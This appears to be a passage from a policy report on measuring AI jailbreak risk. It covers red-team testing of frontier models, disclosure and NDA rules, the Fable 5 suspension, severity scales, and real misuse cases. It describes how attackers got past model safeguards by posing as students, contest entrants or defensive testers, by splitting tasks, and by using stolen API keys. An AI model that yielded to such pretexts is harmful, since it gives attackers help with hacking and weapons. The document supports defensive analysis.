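The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it changed the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing the model's resistance to jailbreaks get worse, and he describes the problem as partly mitigated. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even when both come from the same company within three months.

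SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how testing the finished product can hide a weakness in the underlying model. SecureBio asked several versions with different safeguards for help with evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. But when SecureBio tested an early version with the system's biological classifiers off, the model itself rarely refused. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests in the same situation.

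In that early version, the classifiers provided nearly all the protection. Someone with an unpublished way past them would have met little further resistance, though a tester who saw only the full system would have recorded a perfect score. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the benchmark, even without the classifiers.

Some government tests of GPT-6.2 Astra measure the model's abilities rather than its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models successfully attacked a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The institute had disabled their cyber safeguards, so the result does not show how hard those safeguards are to bypass. It is more useful for estimating uplift, because it suggests what an attacker might gain from a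 jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact. If a new model is much better at hacking, a bypass can add more to the misuse loss than it did before, even if fewer people can find one.

### Advantages that testers have over attackers

Closed tests can make attacks look easier to find than they are for a real attacker. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let the UK institute read the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. The institute also saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. A tester with this access can see which layer flagged an attempt and why, and then revise only that part of the attack, which an ordinary user can't do.

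The results for Astra fit the idea that this access helps. OpenAI's team, which could see the model's private reasoning and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks. The four private firms, which received feedback on blocking decisions, found none that qualified. However, OpenAI's team also had much more computing power and may have counted successes differently. A developer could measure the effect of access by giving half of its testers ordinary accounts and half full access, then comparing how long each group takes to find a jailbreak.

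Skill is the testers' other main advantage. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Private firms also build up experience with one company's safeguards, and several have worked with OpenAI over many launches. A first-time attacker would lack this experience, though a criminal group that specialises in one company's products could build up similar knowledge.

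Real attackers also risk losing their accounts. OpenAI may restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts at prohibited work, and for Astra it applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk. Authorised testers presumably don't face these restrictions. An attacker who fails 300 times before finding a jailbreak may have to spread the attempts over many accounts, which adds time and cost that the published hours don't include.

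Anthropic's public bounty, which produced no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours, gives some idea of how large these advantages might be together. Participants would have found about 170 if they had matched the institute's rate of one every six hours with GPT-5.5. The models and safeguards were different, and the bounty ruled out heavy automation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of skill and access. It still suggests that an analyst should not apply the institute's times to the general public.

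Testers' advantages, such as access to classifier labels, matter much less once a jailbreak leaks or a skilled group sells it, because people can use the finished method without those labels.

### What closed tests miss

Other features of closed testing make systems look safer than they are. Testers usually have little time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. The private firms had more than a month with GPT-5.6. Attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available, and there can be many more of them than there are testers.

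Blocking a reported attack improves the published result immediately, even if a reworked version of the attack still works. The institute expected more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which suggests that it thought the fixes were narrow. The final version of a model also tends to get the least testing. SecureBio received updated launch candidates 11 days before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and the institute never managed to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

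The criteria for a reportable jailbreak can leave weaker attacks out of the results. For GPT-5.6, the private firms concentrated on methods that worked on several examples. That makes sense if an attacker needs help with every step of a long operation, but one who is stuck on a single step might need only a jailbreak for that step. OpenAI's threat model for Astra accounts for this by including task-specific failures that enable an important step towards severe harm.

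Developers also publish selectively. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is a public summary of an internal report, and it omits details that could help attackers. Leaving out the methods is sensible, but the card also omits how many jailbreaks the private firms found and how often two firms found the same one. An analyst could use those counts to estimate how many methods remain undiscovered, and publishing them wouldn't help attackers.

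Governments publish selectively as well. The UK AI Security Institute says in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. OpenAI describes its agreements with the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. Developers that cooperate with outside testers may well have better safeguards than those that don't, in which case the published results make the industry as a whole look safer than it is.

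Developers sometimes publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI reported that the institute had broken GPT-5.6 in every round, the least favourable result in that part of the card. But outsiders can't tell what proportion of such findings gets published, or whether two companies would give the same attack the same severity rating. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would help analysts compare severity. Analysts still wouldn't know how many hours testers spent or how many attacks they found unless companies published those figures too.

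## How disclosure rules shape the public record, and the Claude Fable 5 case

An outside researcher who finds a jailbreak has to get a report to the developer. The developer then has to confirm the jailbreak, judge how serious it is and fix it before anyone can safely publish the details. A finding can get stuck at any of these steps. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes where this happens. Both authors have a stake in the question. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has had trouble getting developers to respond to jailbreak reports.

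### Where a report can stop

In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they had. Such programmes cover problems like stolen data and broken logins.

Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool for jailbreaks because it says they need long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can flag an answer but can't describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI offers an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, and got only an automated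 reply.

Developers may stay silent for legal reasons. If a developer records a danger and doesn't fix it, people could later use that record as evidence in a negligence suit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from frontier AI, though it later backed away from the bill. That suggests companies worry about liability, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a report for this reason. A company with too few people to handle reports could also leave them unanswered. Researchers face legal risk too, because testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies.

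OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's terms, all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither set of terms clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

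Anthropic's disclosure rules for hacking are much more open. On June 30, 2026, it announced a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone can submit without an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. The article's claim that researchers have "nowhere safe" to report dangerous flaws is therefore too strong for hacking, but it is fairer for biological weapons, where someone who is rejected by a bounty or won't sign the NDA has no direct way to report a flaw.

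A developer can also mark a reported attack as fixed when it still works. The Greek news site iGuRu.gr, in *Anthropic* (2026), relays a complaint from a security researcher who had reported two jailbreaks of Claude, both of which Anthropic labelled "resolved". Shortly before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retried one of them, a fictional-scenario attack called Inception, and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher also says that Anthropic didn't reply to further reports. This is one person's account, but if it is accurate, anyone who took "resolved" to mean fixed would have underestimated the risk.

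### The case for secrecy

Developers have a good reason to keep an attack method secret until they fix the flaw it exploits, since anyone who reads the method can use it in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and don't want researchers to post powerful jailbreaks on social media. Secrecy can also make sense after one company has fixed its model, because the same method may work on another company's model.

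It is harder to establish how much attackers gain from publication. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to refine attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), credits the technique with starting a new era of easier jailbreak discovery. But the AI Security Institute itself jailbroke both of the paper's examples, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so they are not evidence that criminals learned anything from the published work.

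The need to keep an attack method secret until it is fixed doesn't justify a permanent ban on saying that it existed. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally agreed to wait a few months before publishing and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow a general description after a fix or a set period. They argue that the current terms protect companies' reputations more than the public.

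Strict terms can also push findings out of the confidential system. Some researchers refuse to sign, and they post their jailbreaks on X instead. Others may sell them, a risk Anthropic has raised when explaining why well-paid legal channels matter.

### How each rule biases the count

| Rule or practice | Effect on the public record | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | Some researchers post their finds, others drop them | Either direction, since posted claims may be exaggerated |
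| NDA with no end date | Finds stay out even after a fix | Too few methods |
| Developer grades severity | Serious finds may get a low rating | Too few serious jailbreaks |
| Publication only after a fix | Published methods mostly no longer work on the fixed model | Tests with public methods make that model look too safe |
| Short bounty on one topic | Finds cluster on whatever earns a reward | Other topics look too safe |

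The fourth row applies even if everyone behaves well. Suppose researchers report every method privately, and each method becomes public only after the developer has fixed the problem. An analyst who tries all the public methods on the current model will find that none works, however many unfixed reports the developer holds. The result confirms that the fixes work but gives almost no information about the next attack.

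Severity grading affects the public record more subtly. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to grade reported jailbreaks as less severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that FAR.AI's contacts at developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. The developers may be right, since testers also have a reason to overstate the severity of what they find. But because grading is open to dispute, "no critical jailbreaks" may describe quite different results at different companies.

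### The suspension of Fable 5

The errors in the table mostly make systems look safer than they are. In June 2026, a report that outsiders couldn't read may have made a system look more dangerous than it was.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and met no objection. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past the safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first. On Thursday evening, Amazon took its report to the administration, and at least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

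On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script checking the connection every minute, and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records that the check failed at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

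The two sides disagree about what happened that day. Officials told Axios they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" from the government of a narrow jailbreak, though it had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique.

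Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak unlocked no special capability. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, reached a similar view. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted on June 16, she described the prompts as ordinary defensive requests to find, fix and test flaws, and denied that they bypassed a guardrail.

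The government has published much less. It described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. An official added that other models didn't worry the administration because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

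That last remark may explain most of the disagreement. Anthropic says the bypass gives access only to low-risk work that the classifiers block as a precaution, in which case the demonstration shows about as much as an attacker would get. If the bypass instead gives access to everything the underlying model can do, the danger depends on the model's full ability, and even a trivial demonstration is alarming. Weaker models can reproduce the results, which supports Anthropic's account but doesn't settle it, because someone else might have got more out of the same technique.

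Amazon has said little beyond a spokesperson's statement that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details of those discussions. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that it was unclear whether the government had asked for the tests.

More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration on June 14 asking it to lift the ban, which they said had taken the best models away from defenders. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then, Anthropic had trained its new classifier against the reported technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Enterprise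 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The evidence suggests that officials overestimated how much the jailbreak added to the misuse loss, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert to whom Anthropic gave the report. The government's decision to lift the controls is consistent with either view, since it may have concluded that the threat was small or that the new classifier had removed it. Even without the prompts, a public summary of what the technique unlocked and which other models could do the same would have let outside experts check the claim within days.

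The suspension may also affect what companies disclose. A legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if it thought the results were inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. If developers disclose less, the public record will contain fewer findings even if the number of working jailbreaks stays the same.

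### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan also included a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. Anthropic later published a fuller draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

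An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
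- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have rated highly, assuming that no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

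On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably rate CJS-0 too, so the zero-gain rule would have guarded against overreaction in June if both sides had agreed on what other models could do. But the rule can also produce a rating that is too low, because a demonstration shows only the minimum a technique can unlock. An assessor should try the jailbreak on harder tasks before giving it a zero.

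The total sets the minimum for the final level, so a developer can't argue a bad score down afterwards. Anthropic or another assessor may raise the level if the formula seems to underestimate the real risk. A new assessment can still come out lower once other tools catch up, as the Log4Shell example shows, so a published rating is hard to interpret without its date.

### When an attacker finds the same method

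The discoverability axis deals directly with undisclosed methods. A technique gets the full score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The outline Anthropic published on June 30 mentioned specialist knowledge but not confidentiality, which first appeared in the fuller draft.

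The two grounds for a zero are very different. The need for months of specialist work hinders every attacker, while a reporter's silence only stops people from learning the method from that reporter. An attack that a good tester finds in an afternoon and keeps confidential could qualify for both the full score and zero, and it is unclear from the draft which applies.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance each month of finding the same method independently, and the developer takes three months to fix it. The chance that an attacker finds it before the fix is

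1 − 0.9³ = 27%

Suppose also that the jailbreak would rate Medium while secret and High once an attacker has it, and that High is four times as serious. Its expected seriousness is then 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 4, or about 1.8 times that of a Medium jailbreak. The figure is rough because an attacker who finds the method late has little time to use it. The monthly chance is also invented, and the rediscovery rates for software flaws are only a loose guide to it. But rating the jailbreak Medium assumes that the chance is zero.

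The rule for raising scores could correct this. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise a score: an output that is dangerous enough by itself, a jailbreak with no near-term fix, and a jailbreak that is worse when combined with other open findings. Independent discovery isn't among them, but the list is open-ended. A developer could commit to raising the score if a second, unconnected researcher reports the same method, if it finds someone using the method in its logs, or if a similar attack on another company's model becomes public.

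These triggers would still miss an attacker who finds the method and saves it for later. It would be safer to base discoverability on how long the reporter took to find the method, and not to lower the score because the method is confidential. That would overrate some methods that stay secret until they are fixed, but it would give the developer a stronger reason to fix easily found ones quickly.

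Lowering a jailbreak's score because it is confidential also makes published ratings harder to compare. A jailbreak that a contracted tester finds will score lower than the same jailbreak posted on X. If a company moves more of its testing under NDAs, its number of High ratings could fall even if its safeguards stay the same.

### Criticism and rival scales

Anthropic modelled its jailbreak scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to the June 30 outline, calls the four criteria a reasonable start but warns against repeating the mistakes of CVSS. A CVSS score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and the US government has stopped using it to set its patching deadlines. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because the same technique is far more dangerous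 against an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot.

The newsletter also objects that the companies whose models get rated would own the rating system. It would prefer a host such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and admits the bias.

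A few days before Anthropic's outline, CNAS had proposed different axes: universality, depth (whether the jailbreak works for single answers, conversations or long agentic tasks), the danger of what it unlocks, and diffusion. Diffusion means how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team up to anyone who can copy a published prompt. An assessor could raise the diffusion score whenever a new group turned out to have the method, but the score would still cover only known holders, so it would be too low if an attacker had the method secretly.

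In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared system would make ratings from different companies easier to compare, but the objection about ownership also applies to an industry body.

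### Clearing houses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreak reports, grade them, warn every affected developer and the government at the same time, and arrange publication after a limited embargo. They base the proposal on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this for software since 1988.

The center has already handled jailbreaks. In April 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned that two methods worked on several companies' services. One, called Inception, is apparently the attack that the researcher in the Greek report found still working on Claude in 2026. A clearing house can make sure that developers, and eventually the public, hear about a problem, but it can't make anyone fix it properly.

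In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into the center's process. It is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each attack, try variants and test them on other companies' models. Such a process could have answered the main question about Amazon's report before the government acted. The executive order of June 2, 2026 also set up a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

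Developers already share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026. Private sharing can protect users of several models, but it adds nothing to the public count unless the Forum publishes how much its members exchange.

A clearing house would help analysts mainly by collecting reports of the same method from different people. It could publish the total number of reports, the number of distinct methods, and the number of methods reported by exactly one person and by exactly two. The Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates need only those figures. The clearing house would also hold a large store of working attacks, so a break-in could do more damage than a leak from a single company.

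### Statistics that would help

Developers could publish several useful figures without describing any method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to fix them, for each model. The first and third of these give an estimate of how many reported methods still work at any moment. If a developer receives *λ* valid reports a month and takes *W* months on average to fix each one, the average number of unfixed methods is

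*L* = *λ* × *W*

With ten reports a month and an average of six weeks to fix them, about 15 reported methods would be working at any time. This estimate assumes that the fixes work. If one method in ten still works after being marked as fixed, there would be 24 such methods after two years, bringing the total to about 39. Developers should therefore also publish how many old jailbreaks they retested and how many still worked.

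A developer could help outsiders judge its grading by publishing how many reports it rejected or marked down, especially if an independent expert had reviewed a sample. For the reports it accepted, it could also state how many hours the finder spent and what access they had.

Outside testers already publish results while keeping their attacks private. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates what it costs an attacker to jailbreak each model reliably. It reports that it could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but could not jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two results are upper bounds on the attacker's cost. The other two show only that FAR.AI's own attacks failed, since the UK AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

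Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The firm keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores harder to inflate by training on known attacks. An insurer would also need the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

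## What observed misuse shows about the methods in use

Testers choose which attacks to run, so their results don't show which methods real attackers prefer. Reports of detected misuse give some direct evidence. In the cases that AI developers, security firms and governments described in 2025 and 2026, attackers mostly lied about their purpose, used stolen or resold access, or picked a model with weak safeguards. None of these cases clearly involved a jailbreak that was new to researchers.

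### Lying about the purpose

Much of the evidence on hosted models comes from Google's investigations into misuse of its Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had started to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The methods attackers used to get around Gemini's safeguards were much less advanced. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a China-linked actor tried to get restricted information by claiming its requests were for a capture-the-flag competition, a legal hacking contest.

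An Iranian group that Google calls MUDDYCOAST posed as university students working on final projects while using Gemini to develop malware. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that the group exposed its control servers' addresses and its encryption keys by asking for help with a script that contained them, which helped defenders disrupt the campaign. In 2026, Google observed another group, UNC2814, telling Gemini to act as a senior security auditor and inventing scenarios to get help with vulnerability research.

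In the best-known case, a Chinese-backed group had Claude agents carry out 80–90% of each operation, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points per intrusion, according to the professional association ISACA. Anthropic, which detected the campaign in September 2025, said the operators got around Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the job into innocent-looking tasks. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The accountancy body ICAEW notes that Claude also made up usernames and passwords and presented public information as secret, so it was less reliable for the group than its 80–90% share of the work suggests.

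OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes Russian-speaking criminals who avoided refusals in a related way. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the criminals asked for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled into malware themselves.

These pretexts all belong to well-known classes of attack, so a red team that tries public methods would probably include something similar. But developers usually publish the class of a bypass, not its wording. A report that an actor "posed as a student" could describe a first attempt or the fiftieth revision of a prompt that works unusually well. Most of these cases also date from 2025, and the same pretexts may fail against newer safeguards such as those on Fable 5.

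There is less information about terrorist groups. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. The group may not need secret methods. In research by one of the pair, combinations of simple public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

### ARTEX and models with few safeguards

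Attacks with AI agents grew quickly in autumn 2026, and many of them used ARTEX, an open-source program for testing a network's security. The user describes a goal, and ARTEX uses a language model of the user's choice to plan and run the hacking steps. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the FBI analysed ARTEX installations controlled by attackers and found that Chinese models were the most common. DeepSeek's Flash models were used most because they were capable and fairly cheap, and had no observable guardrails when the attacker described the job as penetration testing.

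Calling the work a security test was enough for these attackers. They didn't need an undisclosed method, and they apparently didn't need to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model either.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed lower costs for attackers largely to the hacking programs, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, also quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Those weaknesses, such as forgotten keys, are in the victims' networks, so the statement is not evidence of whether the attackers' jailbreaks were new.

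The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning dated December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) Investigators can recognise AI agents by how quickly they make decisions, modify failed requests and use newly found passwords. These signs identify the attacker's tool on the victim's network but reveal little about how the attacker got the model to do this.

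The table lists the main cases, including one involving key theft. For entries marked "uncertain", the accounts mostly describe what happened to the victim, whose logs seldom show which model sent the commands.

| Attacker | Model | Way past the safeguards | How it came to light | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-backed group, 2025 | Claude | Claimed to be testing defences, split up the work | Anthropic's monitoring | About 30 targets, a few breached |
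| China-linked actor, 2025 | Gemini | Claimed to be in a hacking contest | Google's investigation | Attempts to get restricted information |
| MUDDYCOAST, 2025 | Gemini | Posed as students | Google's investigation | Custom malware, campaign disrupted |
| UNC2814, 2026 | Gemini | Expert persona, invented scenarios | Google's investigation | Support for vulnerability research |
| ARTEX users attacking South Korean financial firms, 2026 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Investigation of the attacks | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |
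| Chinese state-backed actors using ARTEX against ConnectWise, 2026 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Microsoft linked the attack to ARTEX | Attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer organisations |
| "ARTEX-Harvester" operator, 2026 | Uncertain | Uncertain | The security firm Wiz matched technical traces | More than a dozen organisations targeted, secrets stolen |
| Chinese-linked groups stealing AI keys, 2026 | Whatever the keys unlocked | Stolen access | Amazon's decoy servers | Stolen keys and AI use |

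The South Korean and ConnectWise figures come from the FBI's November alert, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. They are the clearest measures of harm in the table, but no bypass is known for those attacks. Undisclosed methods were probably unnecessary, given how many ARTEX users chose models with weak safeguards, but an analyst can't show that nobody used one.

At least one attacker did have a new exploit, though it targeted software rather than an AI model. Google found a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely, and it thinks it may have prevented the attack. The case is relevant to uplift because it suggests a model can help produce undisclosed attacks on software even if the attacker uses an ordinary method to get that help.

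### Stolen and resold access

A stolen API key lets an attacker use a hosted model at someone else's expense. Greig reports that Amazon found groups running a self-sustaining business in which they used stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the attackers used ARTEX to search for AI applications exposed to the internet, and Amazon recorded them on decoy servers.

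In a smaller decoy experiment, described in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) planted fake Amazon cloud credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Over six days, one operator working from six machines stole 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried the credentials on the cheapest text-generating model on Amazon's AI service. These calls look like tests of whether the credentials worked, so they don't show which model the operator wanted to use.

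Attackers who use stolen access still face the model's safeguards, but they have less to fear from an account ban because the banned accounts belong to other people. They can also get past identity checks, because the developer sees a legitimate customer. An estimate of an attacker's costs that includes replacing banned accounts may be too high for anyone with a supply of stolen keys.

Criminals also sell each other access to AI models. Researchers at the security firm Sophos saw a seller called "CyberThreat" offer brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, while another, "VOLTIC", advertised access to several models as a cost-effective service. Both sellers were new to the underground markets, and their posts quickly attracted interest and endorsements. However, an advert is weak evidence of a sale, and endorsements may come from the seller's friends.

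Some sellers advertise a special criminal model but resell an ordinary one. One example is Xanthorox, a toolkit that relied on existing commercial AI despite claims of a custom model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of Google's February 2026 findings. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* also covers the role of stolen keys in this trade. Counting the criminal "models" on sale would therefore overstate how many separate systems criminals have, and blocking one commercial account could disable several products.

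### What a price can show

*Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed public survey of this market, studied 212 malicious services built on language models and recovered 182 prompts for bypassing the safeguards of public models. One service, DarkGPT, charged 78 cents for 50 messages, while EscapeGPT charged $64.98 a month. Those prices date from around 2023, when models and safeguards were much weaker. There appears to be no comparable survey of prices for 2026.

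If a service works and anyone can buy it, an attacker needs to pay at most its price, plus whatever they spend finding a reliable seller, for help with the tasks it can do. If a $65 monthly subscription gives real help with phishing, that help costs at most about $65 a month, even if a red team needed many hours to find its own jailbreak. The subscription price doesn't set a limit for help with a biological weapon unless tests have shown that the service can provide it.

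The price is weak evidence of how hard the method was to find. A seller with 200 subscribers at $65 a month takes in $13,000 a month, which could pay for weeks of expert work. The price may also be low because the seller stole the access, the product barely works, or customers have a good free alternative. Suppose a criminal would earn $5,000 using a jailbroken hosted model and $4,800 using an open model that costs $50 to run. The open model would leave them with $4,750, so they would pay at most $250 for the jailbroken one. A price of $250 would then mainly reflect how good the open model is.

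Prices also leave out methods that nobody offers for sale. A state agency that built its own jailbreak doesn't advertise it, and the most valuable methods may be sold privately. Still, if the price of a working bypass on one model rises while the models and the alternatives stay the same, that is some evidence that its safeguards have improved. An analyst would need to make regular test purchases to track that price, since asking prices for products that don't work aren't evidence about safeguards.

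### What the record leaves out

A developer can report only the misuse of its own systems that it detects and chooses to disclose. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's first year of threat data. Skilled attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable attackers do.

Undisclosed methods are especially likely to be missing from records of observed misuse, because a good one lets harmful requests pass as ordinary traffic. Suppose a tenth of the people misusing a hosted model have such a method and the rest use familiar pretexts. If the developer detects 40% of those using pretexts and 2% of those with undisclosed methods, only about one detected case in 180 will involve an undisclosed method. A report on 50 detected cases would then have a 76% chance of containing none. If both groups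 were equally easy to detect, that chance would be 0.5%. The real detection rates are unknown, so a year without such a case is weak evidence that undisclosed methods are rare. Attackers who save a method for a stronger model wouldn't appear in the record either.

Many known cases came to light because the attacker was careless. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes ARTEX agents that put words like "pentest" in the names of accounts and files they created. In the ARTEX-Harvester campaign, the operator used more than 220 internet addresses against a single target but left numbered labels that helped link the victims. The NCSC warned that attacks may become harder to spot if future tools are designed to be stealthier.

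The FBI's finding about Chinese models has a similar weakness if investigators could mostly examine consoles that their owners had left open to the internet. A more careful operator would hide the console and might also choose a different model. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) counted 1,465 machines running exposed copies. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) relays a count of 8,427 exposed consoles in data from June 1 to November 24. Of these, 90% first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on October 8. The count is cumulative and includes consoles belonging to researchers and legitimate testers, so it doesn't measure the number of attackers.

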